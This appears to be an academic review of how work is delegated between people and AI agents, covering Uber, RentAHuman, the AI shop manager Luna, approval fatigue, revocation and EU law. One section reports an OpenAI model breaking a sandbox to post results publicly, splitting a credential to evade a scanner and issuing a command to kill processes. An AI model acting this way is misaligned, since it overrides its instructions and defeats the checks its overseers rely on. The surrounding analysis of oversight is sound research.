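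People may also care about who starts a handover. Adam, Diebel and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating autonomy and control in human-AI delegation*, distinguish task allocation that the technology invokes from allocation that the user invokes. The party that starts a handover may not be the one that delegates the work. If an agent offers to finish a half-written letter and the writer agrees, the agent has started the handover, but the writer is the delegator.

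*When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* (2025) reports a later experiment by the same four researchers. People felt less competent and were less satisfied with an AI agent when it offered help unprompted than when it waited to be asked. Hemmer's participants, by contrast, had gained confidence. This may be because an unrequested offer suggests that a person needs help, whereas passing her a case suggests that she is good at it. The experiments differ in other ways too, so this is only a guess.

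### Many algorithms and many drivers

Unlike a radiologist and a program, Uber is not close to the dyad that Baird and Maruping had in mind. In *When Algorithms Delegate to Humans*, Stelmaszak, Möhlmann and Sørensen (2025) use patent data and interviews with drivers and passengers to describe many algorithms delegating to many people at once, which they call *distributed delegation*. Appraisal, distribution and coordination all become *collective*, because no single algorithm carries them out, and *hybrid*, because the algorithms can't do any of them without input from people.

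When a passenger requests a car, the software may appraise nearby drivers using ratings from hundreds of earlier passengers. Which driver gets the offer depends on the price, a matching rule and which drivers have already declined. Once the trip begins, data from the driver's phone and another rating from the passenger help with coordination. *Algorithmic Management* (Benlian, Wiener and colleagues, 2022) describes Uber's software as matching drivers with customers, setting prices, evaluating drivers from customer ratings and sensors, and, in extreme cases, reprimanding or even firing them.

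Stelmaszak and colleagues use this to challenge the dyad. If Amina got the station job because Ben declined it and Carla's rating had slipped, the explanation lies in the comparison between drivers, which a study of Amina and the app would leave out. A defender of the framework could reply that any network breaks down into pairs, and that a researcher can study the software with each driver in turn. That would describe what each driver received, but it would still omit the comparison that explains why. The dyad is therefore adequate for the refund agent and its manager, but the framework needs a larger unit for a platform.

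The study also challenges claims that algorithms have gained unprecedented autonomy, since these algorithms could delegate only by drawing on what people supplied. The defender has a better reply here, which is that needing other people's information is compatible with having discretion. A human dispatcher also relies on drivers to tell her where they are and on passengers to complain, and we still say that she decides who gets the next fare.

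The finding undermines the idea that the software runs the business by itself. Benlian and colleagues point out that people are often still responsible for configuring such systems, even when algorithms carry out the rules automatically. Under Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, Uber would be the delegator and its algorithms the instrument.

Neither patents nor accounts from drivers and passengers show exactly how the software made a particular match. A patent describes something a company wants to protect but may never have built, and drivers and passengers see only what the app shows them.

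### AI agents that hire strangers

Uber's software assigns rides within a business that Uber designed. In February 2026, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can pay people to do jobs the agents can't. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions an agent helping to run a convention that paid someone to deliver more beer when it noticed supplies were low. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that by July the platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, and that a company or developer is usually behind the agent.

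It is hard to tell how many of the jobs come from agents. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings on 20 February and found that 99 (33%) had been posted through interfaces meant for programs. People can also use these interfaces, and programs can use the ordinary website, so the figure isn't a count of the jobs that AI agents decided to post.

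*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) instead used the requester labels attached to listings. In a sample from 31 May, almost all of it from RentAHuman, 72 of 779 tasks (9%) had a label naming an agent or bot, and 676 were labelled human. In the earlier sample, from February, 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", including all 99 that came through the interfaces for programs, so the 9% doesn't show that agents were posting a smaller share of tasks by May.

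Workers therefore have no reliable way to know whether a person or software is hiring them. If they believe the client is a person, their views on taking orders from software can't affect their conduct.

Hidden action is a serious problem for clients that can't visit the site, so they demand proof in their listings. YeckehZaare found that 37% of the tasks asked for a photograph, 31% for something that identified the worker, and 19% for work, availability or evidence more than once. These demands protect the client, but they place a burden on the worker that the advertised price doesn't show. Tasks with an agent or bot label required action in the physical world more often than the others (75% against 45%), as one would expect. But they came from only 20 display names, so a few busy clients could explain the difference.

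The client's conduct can also be hidden. Mehta and Deshkumar found 37 listings marked as completed, but 35 of them recorded no worker as having filled a place. The clients may have taken the work and closed the job without paying, or they may have just changed their minds. An Ars Technica reporter earned nothing from two days of gig work on RentAHuman (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

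The convention's agent seems to have had real authority over a small purchase, since it noticed the shortage, chose how to fix it and paid. For most listings, outsiders cannot tell whether the idea was the agent's or someone else's. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also warns against generalising from early measurements of this one platform.

### The shop manager called Luna

The start-up Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, on 1 April 2026 and put Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna had a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. It advertised for staff, held about 20 interviews and chose whom to hire. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. The Indian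 Express' *AI hiring humans?* reports that Andon Labs' founders also helped with the lease and permits.

In August, Andon Labs announced what it called the first known case of an AI boss firing a human employee. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* shows that Luna did little of this unprompted. Luna had written an attendance policy under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a written warning, but it lost track of the policy and excused the worker each time. When the lab's staff eventually asked it to search its memory for the handbook, it proposed a verbal warning. It recommended dismissal only after they told it that formal conversations had already taken place. Business Today's *AI boss fires human employee after repeated lateness*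 adds that Luna offered a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative, and that staff reviewed the recommendation and held the last conversation themselves.

In Fama and Jensen's terms, people prompted the proposal, ratified it and implemented it. Luna contributed a recommendation, which changed when the staff supplied a missing fact. It had no formal authority to dismiss anyone and little real authority, because the people reviewing its recommendation had more information about the case than it did.

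Luna could monitor the worker's conduct through clock-in times and a camera on the front door. When the worker said they would arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was no problem, and the worker clocked in at 11:08. An employee said in Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* that it was the easiest job he had ever had. Economists recommend monitoring on the assumption that a delegator who sees shirking will act on it. None of Guggenberger's four causes quite covers a delegator that has the evidence but doesn't act.

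Luna seems to have had more authority over everyday business. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes Luna ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards and changing employees' schedules without prior approval from a person. When a checkout tool broke, Luna returned the problem to the people it calls its Board. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, but Luna's mistakes also suggest independence. It once got the staff schedule wrong, and while hiring a painter it selected Afghanistan from a menu, which a person checking each step would probably have noticed.

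Luna's authority still had limits. Another program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab if Luna breaks a rule, so that staff can intervene. The lab's co-founder Lukas Petersson said the lab would also step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision.

Almost every detail of the case comes from Andon Labs. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the company. Andon Labs has good reason to make its agent sound independent, so its admission that staff had to prompt the dismissal is more believable than the announcement that an AI had fired someone.

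## Taking a decision back

Andon Labs' staff can step in if Luna breaks a rule, but stepping in can mean several things. Suppose Luna has ordered far too much tinned seafood.

| What the staff do | Example | What Luna may do next |
|---|---|---|
| Override one action | Cancel the order | Place another one tomorrow |
| Narrow the scope | Require approval for orders above $500 | Place small orders freely |
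| Pause | Block the company card for a week | Order nothing until they unblock it |
| End the arrangement | Give the ordering to an employee for good | Order nothing |

Revocation means taking back a delegated right. Narrowing the right's scope revokes part of it, a pause revokes it temporarily, and ending the arrangement revokes all of it. Cancelling an order doesn't revoke Luna's right to place the next one, even if staff cancel so many bad orders that they are doing much of Luna's job.

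Revocation also differs from an agent returning a task itself, as Luna did when it passed the broken checkout tool to its Board. An agent returns a task only if it recognises that it is stuck, so the company needs revocation for cases where the agent sees nothing wrong. Researchers should count the two separately, or an agent that sensibly asks for help will look as unreliable as one that people had to stop.

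### Ten mistakes in a thousand actions

Taking a decision back from an agent works only if someone notices the problem, has the authority to act, and acts before the effects can't be undone. That person must also be able to cut off the agent's access, and someone must still be able to do the task.

Suppose a company's agent takes 1,000 actions a day, such as paying suppliers and changing orders, and gets ten of them wrong. A reviewer checks the log every hour. By the time she checks, five of the ten mistakes are irreversible. She spots and reverses three of the other five, so seven mistakes stand, even though the company can truthfully say that a person checks the agent's work every hour.

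A reviewer who spotted every mistake would recover five of the ten. If the company instead held every action until after the hourly check, the original reviewer would recover six, despite still missing 40% of the mistakes. Holding actions therefore helps more here than perfect attention would. But holding everything would also delay 990 correct actions, so the company would probably hold only the actions it couldn't undo.

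The reviewer can make mistakes too. If half of the 990 correct actions are still reversible when she checks, and she wrongly reverses 1% of those, she undoes about five correct actions while reversing three bad ones.

All of this is overriding. Revocation changes who handles future actions, so the company has to compare the agent with whoever would replace it. If staff get 2% of these actions wrong, taking all of them back from the agent would raise the number of mistakes from ten a day to 20. But suppose eight of the agent's ten mistakes occur among the 50 daily actions that involve new suppliers. If staff took back only those 50, they would make about one mistake instead of the agent's eight, and the daily total would fall from ten to about three.

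### When approval becomes routine

The reviewer's 60% may be too high. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. To find out whether people would catch a dangerous one, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At the overall refusal rate, the reviewer would recover less than one mistake a day instead of three.

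Anthropic's automated check, which reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught only six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in defending its new default. The fall in refusals during a session is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, because the setting stayed the same throughout. But the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

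Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan covers a whole piece of work, whereas a permission request may concern one command out of dozens. Users may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they spotted a danger, so the rejection rates for plans and permission requests don't measure the same thing. Still, a company would probably get more from a reviewer by asking her fewer, larger questions.

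By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a permission request. To revoke that permission later, a user has to remember that the rule exists.

Somebody who no longer approves each step can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's study of its users, which The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (stretches of the agent's work in response to the user) and experienced users in about 9%. The higher rate could reflect closer supervision, but the product's settings also contribute. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so new users could refuse a step without interrupting.

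An interruption rate can't show whether people notice problems, because nobody knows how many of the 91% of turns without an interruption needed one. It also counts overrides together with revocations. A developer who stops the agent to correct a file name and then lets it continue has overridden one decision without revoking the agent's authority to make others.

### Permission to press the button

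A reviewer who notices a problem may have good reasons to keep quiet. Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, argues in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that companies must name a person who can stop the agent and not penalise that person for doing so. Otherwise, he says, nobody will stop the agent.

This is one consultant's opinion, but the incentive is easy to see. If the agent's 1,000 actions are spread over a ten-hour day, pausing it for an hour holds up about 99 correct actions and prevents one mistake. People notice the delay but not the mistake it prevented. A company that judges its reviewer by how much work gets done will therefore penalise her for stopping the agent, even if no rule forbids it.

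Companies often have little evidence that their reviewers have such authority. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that teams assume an organisational chart is enough. A chart can show that a reviewer has formal authority, but not real authority. A record of the last time someone stopped the agent, and of how their manager responded, would be better evidence.

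### Keeping the skill to take over

Taking a decision back achieves little if nobody can make it any more. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators lose skills they don't practise, and machines tend to fail in unusual conditions, when operators need more skill than before.

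*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experienced doctors can lose skill within months of starting to work with AI. The study covered four centres in Poland that had introduced software to help doctors find polyps. It compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. If skill explains the whole difference, the doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

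The researchers didn't randomly assign patients or doctors, so the patients examined without the software may have changed, or the doctors may have become busier. The study is a good reason to measure skill after delegating a task, though it can't show how quickly people in other jobs would lose theirs.

Some employees may never acquire the skill needed to take a decision back. Fern Halper, an industry analyst whom TechTarget interviewed, describes call centres where AI agents do the routine work and pass exceptions to people. Junior staff used to learn the process from the routine work, and without it they are less prepared for the exceptions.

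People can also lose knowledge while becoming more accurate. *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (2021), by Fügener and colleagues, examines what happens to "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know and the AI doesn't. In the experiments, people who received an AI's advice got more answers right, but their answers became more alike. In simulations of groups that pooled their members' judgements, groups with AI advice did far worse than groups without it.

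This matters for revocation because a reviewer who has come to judge cases the way the AI does will miss its mistakes, even if she passes a test of her overall accuracy. The participants were taking advice, however, so the study is less direct evidence about someone who delegates a task entirely and never sees the AI's answers.

The kitchenware manager could reduce both losses. She already reviews eight of the agent's claims each evening. If she decided each one before looking at the agent's decision, she would stay in practice and form her own view, and the review would still take roughly 48 minutes.

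### Cutting off access

An agent may hold several passwords, have jobs scheduled for the night, and have passed part of its work to other agents. Closing the chat window may leave all of this in place. A company therefore needs a record of every permission it has granted and a way to withdraw each one without the agent's cooperation.

Software can withdraw some permissions without waiting for a person to notice a problem. In Claude Code's automatic mode, Anthropic's check blocks actions that look dangerous. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. This partial revocation returns decisions to the same people who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, although a user who has just seen the agent blocked three times may read the next request more carefully.

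Even complete withdrawal doesn't repair what the agent has already done. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a review of 259 works on AI systems that build things such as documents and software, finds that the difficulty of such work depends partly on whether failures become visible while someone can still repair them. It recommends rechecking whatever a change affects. If an agent entered a wrong price on Monday and placed orders based on it until Thursday, whoever takes over has to correct the price and find those orders.

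### Writing down how control returns

Companies could settle many of these matters before they start an agent. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) argues that companies seldom do so explicitly, and that the decisions end up scattered through prompts and software settings. The paper's *delegated-autonomy boundary* is the set of decisions about what a company may delegate to an agent, how much authority the agent has, what oversight it works under, and how control returns to people.

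One proposal uses two documents. In the first, a team must justify using an agent at all. The team should prefer something simpler if, for example, a fixed procedure already works, nobody can verify the results, or the actions are irreversible or high-stakes. The team must also state in advance how much better the agent has to be. For a system that coordinates patients' discharge from hospital, one threshold is a 20% reduction in delays over 90 patients.

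The second document sets the terms of the delegation, including three levels of authority:

| Level | What the agent may do | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Act without review | Read the patient's chart and compare medication lists |
| Advisory | Propose an action for a person to approve | Draft the discharge instructions |
| Prohibited | Never act, whatever its instructions | Sign the discharge order or change a standing medication order |

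In Holmström's delegation contract, an agent moves up a tier as it earns more autonomy. Arora and colleagues sort individual actions instead, so one agent works at all three levels at once. This makes it easier to narrow the agent's scope. If the agent starts misreading medication lists, the hospital can move the comparison of those lists to the advisory level and leave scheduling at its current level. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately, even as its capability grows. A hospital could therefore keep an action at the advisory level even when the agent performs it well.

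The document also specifies when the agent must stop. In the hospital example, it stops if chart data has been missing for two hours, if a system is unavailable, or if a clinician overrides it. It refers unresolved conflicts to a clinician after a set number of attempts. If it runs out of time, it hands the case to the on-call clinician with enough context that she doesn't have to reconstruct what it has done. Arora and colleagues point out that someone has to decide whether to let an agent keep trying, and that failing to decide is a common cause of runaway behaviour.

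After the model changes, the hospital must retest the limits of the agent's authority as well as its accuracy. It also needs a plan for going back to the earlier version.

Arora and colleagues developed the proposal with two senior practitioners and have not yet tested it in a real organisation. It covers authority, access and stopping in some detail, but it does not require the hospital to check that the clinician on call can still do the work, which Bainbridge would have asked about first.

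### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew authority from one of its own models and later restored some of it. The model could work on a problem for very long periods without help. OpenAI had allowed limited, monitored internal use, but paused it after the model took actions that the company had not anticipated in its earlier tests.

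In one case, the model was trying to improve a public benchmark for training small language models. It was told to post results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it tried to follow the benchmark's own instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. A sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access, prevented the submission. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its work.

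In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected a login credential in its code and blocked it. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program ran, openly stating that this was to get round the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a reviewer approving one action at a time might have allowed them all.

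OpenAI changed four things before restoring access:

- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that those they missed were all low in severity. On that basis, it restored limited internal access with monitoring. Several weeks later, on 20 July, it had still seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

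This was a pause followed by a new delegation on stricter terms. The account comes from OpenAI alone and gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the new terms are. The "low severity" label may also depend partly on luck. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on the machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

The new terms still depend on users' attention. When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether it was a false alarm and may let the model continue. OpenAI has been adjusting the monitor to interrupt less often without weakening it. Fewer false alarms might help users take real alarms seriously, but the company doesn't report how often users let a paused session continue.

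OpenAI could stop the model, but it couldn't take back the GitHub submission. It closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. This seems to have done no harm because the method was a real improvement, though a password or a customer's medical record would have spread just as easily.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. The requirement would probably apply to an agent that rejects job applicants, but not to one that only refunds kitchenware.

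Under *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand the system's limits and monitor it for problems;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

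The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk of the kind the EU AI Act defines, the law requires it to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

These articles cover most of the conditions for revocation, but unevenly. A right to reverse an output doesn't make a completed payment recoverable. Overseers must be competent, but neither article expressly requires them to keep practising the work the system has taken over.

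Awareness of automation bias may do little to reduce it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after reviewing many requests, and the employer decides how many approvals one person handles in a day.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

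Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automatic refusal of a loan is the standard example. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

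A successful challenge overrides one decision, but the software keeps its authority to decide everyone else's case. A bank could lose a hundred such challenges and go on using the same system unless it treated them as evidence about how well the system works.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidance that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid it by having an employee approve everything. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must provide meaningful oversight. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally decides.

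The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would abandon the present structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*), so the existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

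## Turning the framework into testable research

The EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to monitor and stop a high-risk system. An experiment could test whether people delegate more when they have both abilities than when they have only one. Baird and Maruping's framework includes both, as observability and controllability, but does not predict how they combine.

### Why a framework came first

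A framework names a set of parts and possible connections between them. An explanatory model predicts that one thing will rise or fall with another, and includes a reason and the conditions under which the prediction holds. The technology acceptance model is explanatory because it predicts that people who think a system is useful will have more intention of using it, and a survey could find that they don't.

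Baird and Maruping offer a framework, which they describe as scaffolding for later theories. This suited the special issue of MIS Quarterly in which it appeared. In *Next-Generation Information Systems Theorizing* (2021), the issue's editors, Burton-Jones, Butler and colleagues, say they wanted articles that would get other researchers to pursue a new theory's implications. They class Baird and Maruping's article as a reformulation, meaning a considerable alteration of existing theory, and say that theories of use need an "accompanying" theory of delegation. A model of one kind of software would have been easier to test but would have given other researchers less to build on.

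An obvious objection is that the framework can explain any outcome, so no outcome could refute it. Suppose the kitchenware shop's refund agent has a good month. If the manager raises its refund limit, a favourable appraisal explains her decision. If she leaves the limit alone, perhaps she prefers to decide large claims herself, and if she lowers it, perhaps the situation has become less stable. Any of these explanations might be true, but the shop's owner couldn't have used the framework to predict what the manager would do.

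Burton-Jones and colleagues would rather researchers treated a theory as a lens than as the truth, since a lens can be valuable for the questions it raises. That is a fair reason to use the framework to choose what to study, because theories of use gave researchers no reason to ask how software delegates to people. But researchers also need a way to discard a bad lens. They could compare models that use the framework's terms with simpler ones. If a model with appraisal, distribution and coordination predicts next month's delegation no better than one question about trust, the extra terms aren't worth keeping.

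### Choosing what goes into a model

Baird and Maruping provide guidelines for deriving a testable model. In outline, the researcher chooses the person, artefact, task, mechanism and outcome, and states what the model leaves out.

A study needs to distinguish how much people delegate from how well the work turns out. In the image experiments, people who delegated more under advice still did no better than the AI alone. A study also needs to distinguish between mechanisms, because a better log might change how competent an agent seems (appraisal) or how easily its user can correct it (coordination).

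The framework is open to the objection that it is hard to refute, because it has so many parts that a researcher can always blame a failed prediction on one she didn't measure. She can partly answer this objection by listing what her model leaves out beforehand and keeping those omissions the same for every group, which gives her fewer ways to explain away a failed prediction.

The 2026 call for papers from the Journal of Management Information Systems contains a similar checklist. A paper fits if it clearly identifies at least one of five things: the delegated goal, the agent's autonomy, the data or tools it can reach, the consequential action it takes, and the arrangements for governing that action. The editors won't consider purely speculative essays. The list places more emphasis than the 2021 guidelines on what the software can access and affect, so it is a useful supplement for studies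 of AI agents.

### An experiment on seeing and stopping

One testable hypothesis is that greater observability increases delegation only when the delegator can also intervene. For example, a manager who sees her agent about to pay a false claim benefits from seeing it only if she can stop the payment. The DoubleAgents study could not test this hypothesis because its system combined displays with explicit limits.

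The people are adults who have handled customer complaints, and the artefact is a scripted refund agent that decides 90% of claims correctly. The task is to settle claims of $20 to $100. The proposed mechanism is coordination, and the outcome is the share of claims people delegate. The model leaves out claims the agent sends back, the influence of colleagues, and effects that take longer than an hour to develop.

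The researchers randomly assign participants to four groups and tell everyone the agent's accuracy. Participants watch the agent settle 20 practice claims under their group's terms. They then choose whether to decide or delegate each of 40 further claims, and they earn 10 cents for every correct final decision. They may leave when they finish, so reviewing the agent's work keeps them there longer. The percentages in this table are invented to illustrate the pattern the hypothesis predicts.

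| What participants see after delegating | The agent's decision is final | Participants have a minute to change it |
|---|---|---|
| The amount only | 40% delegated | 45% delegated |
| The amount, the evidence and the agent's reason | 40% delegated | 60% delegated |

The fuller log adds 15 percentage points when participants can change the decision and nothing when they can't.

The software records each choice to delegate, so the main measure doesn't depend on what people say they would do. It also records every delegated decision that a participant reopens or changes, because someone who delegates all 40 claims and then redoes them is still making the decisions. After the practice round, participants estimate how many of the next ten claims the agent would get right and how many they would get right themselves. If these estimates are similar in all four groups, differences in how participants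 appraise the agent's ability and their own are unlikely to explain the result.

The hypothesis fails if the fuller log doesn't raise delegation even among people who can change decisions. It also fails if the log clearly raises delegation among people who can't, since they would then seem to value observability for its own sake. People may instead delegate more when they can change decisions, regardless of which log they see. Observability would then explain little of the effect, and the result would resemble the finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people accept an imperfect model more readily when they can adjust it slightly.

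Testing the word "only" requires a larger experiment. Suppose the share people delegate has a standard deviation of 25 points, and the researchers decide beforehand to ignore any effect smaller than five points. About 90 people in each group would give them an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point difference between the columns. But a small study can easily miss a real effect, so showing that the log has practically no effect when decisions are final takes about 430 people in each of the two groups with final decisions. With 90 in each of the other two groups, the total is about 1,040 people.

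If the hypothesis failed, that would not refute the framework, since observability might still matter in some other way. But the researchers would have learned something definite about refund agents, and a company might stop paying for detailed logs that nobody can act on.

### Beyond one person and one artefact

Several researchers have tried to study larger units. Svensson and Keller cite work by Ellinger and colleagues (2021) that extends the framework to agentic platforms, and the Uber study found that appraisal was spread across many drivers, passengers and algorithms. For platforms, the framework would need to describe a choice among many possible proxies as well as one party's opinion of another.

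Software developers are also missing from the dyad. Khumalo and Gharaie (2023), in *Implications of Including the Developer in the IS Delegation Framework*, took cases from 12 published sources and used the 2021 guidelines to check that the cases qualified. They conclude that developers influence an artefact's attributes, its evolution and the mechanisms of delegation, and largely define its agency. Adding developers would help explain why a refund agent's behaviour changes even when the manager, her instructions and the claims stay the same. Because the study relies on other people's descriptions, it is better at identifying what developers do than at measuring how much it matters.

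A company is a larger unit still. *Teaming Up with Intelligent Agents* (Jakob, Schüll and colleagues, 2024) starts from the *work system*, the people and machines that together produce something for customers. Its example is programmers who use GitHub Copilot. Each programmer and her assistant form a dyad, but their code has to fit into a project that other people and assistants are also working on. Two programmers can therefore each delegate sensibly and still produce code that doesn't work together.

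Jakob and colleagues reviewed 45 publications and derived 16 dimensions for describing such collaboration. They searched mainly in research on robots because that field covers shared tasks, although they acknowledge that current robots don't fully meet their definition of an intelligent agent. Researchers would need to check whether the dimensions apply to language-model agents. They would also need to choose which dimensions to study, since even with only two values each, 16 dimensions give 65,536 possible arrangements. More generally, Burton-Jones and colleagues argue that studying a whole system may produce shallow findings about many things, while studying a small part may produce detailed findings about something trivial.

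### AI agents that delegate onward

One AI agent can pass work to another, which may pass part of it to a third. Allmendinger, Bonenberger and colleagues give an example in *Multi-Agent AI*. A customer sends an insurer photographs of a damaged car and asks whether her policy covers the repair. If people handled the request, a service representative would interpret the question, an analyst would check the contract, and a claims processor would compare earlier cases. In the proposed system, AI agents share this work and decide the order of the steps as they go.

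The paper is conceptual and uses the insurer to illustrate its five-layer scheme. The layers are the underlying model, each agent's ability to perceive and act, the coordination of agents, the workflow, and the interface through which people or other systems reach the agents. These layers describe how a system of agents works, but a theory of delegation also has to account for decision rights.

An agent can delegate only a right it holds. If an insurer gives decisions about cover directly to one agent, another agent that sends it a question about cover delegates nothing, because it never held the right to decide. A researcher who treated every message between agents as a delegation would therefore count far too many.

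The framework would also need a rule on whether a proxy may pass on a right, and a measure of how well the limits on that right survive each handover. Suppose the insurer attaches four conditions, including one to involve a person if anybody was hurt. If each condition has a 95% chance of surviving each handover, and losses are independent, the chance that all four survive three handovers is 0.95¹², or about 54%. The 95% is invented, but researchers could measure the real figure by planting conditions in a task and checking which ones the last agent still follows. They could vary the number of handovers, and whether the conditions are passed on as text or as permissions that the software enforces. Chains of AI agents suit this experiment because a computer can record every message.

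Even counting the parties to a delegation is difficult. Allmendinger and colleagues report that scholars disagree about whether a program with several AI modules qualifies as a multi-agent system or whether the agents must also have distinct identities and goals. For research on delegation, a practical rule would be to count two agents separately when one has a permission the other lacks.

Both of the year's calls for papers mention chains of this kind. The Journal of Management Information Systems asks how organisations can prevent agents that optimise local goals from undermining the organisation's wider ones. For instance, an insurer's first agent might close enquiries quickly by guessing at what the photographs don't show. *Shaping the Future of Agentic Systems* (2026), from the Scandinavian Journal of Information Systems, invites work on what effectiveness means when the user is no longer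 the primary agent, including when systems interact with each other.

### Proxies that change

The framework's feedback loop works only if past results help predict future ones. When a supplier replaces the model behind the refund agent, the manager may have a record of a thousand decisions that were all made by the old model. Even between updates, Allmendinger and colleagues note, slight changes in a model's input can have effects that are hard to foresee.

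Researchers could study this with another two-by-two experiment. The agent either improves halfway through or stays the same, and participants either hear about an update or don't. If people who hear of an update that changed nothing start checking the agent more, they are responding to the news rather than to the results. If people who hear nothing keep their old limits long after the agent has improved, they are giving too much weight to its old record. The framework would then need appraisals that expire, and a date and version for each of the software's endowments.

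Academic publishing is slow compared with these updates. Full papers for the Journal of Management Information Systems are due by 1 February 2027, with final decisions expected in summer 2028. By then, suppliers will probably have replaced most of the agents studied in the papers. Findings about how people respond to an update should remain relevant for longer than findings about how accurate one agent was.

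### Preferences that people have to infer

Appraisal in the framework covers the other party's endowments, but the manager also has to infer the agent's preferences. A related question, from the Scandinavian call, is how people negotiate goals when an organisation introduces a system for one purpose and the system embodies goals of its own.

Suppose that with equally convincing photographs, the refund agent pays 90% of $30 claims but only 70% of $90 claims. The odds of payment fall from 9 to about 2.3, or by roughly 20% for every extra $10. This measures the agent's reluctance to pay expensive claims but doesn't explain the reluctance. The agent may be protecting the shop's money, which is a preference, or it may have learned that expensive claims are more often false, which is a belief. The manager could tell the agent that false claims are equally common at every price and run the same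 cases again. If the gap stayed the same, a preference would become the more likely explanation, although the agent might have ignored the information.

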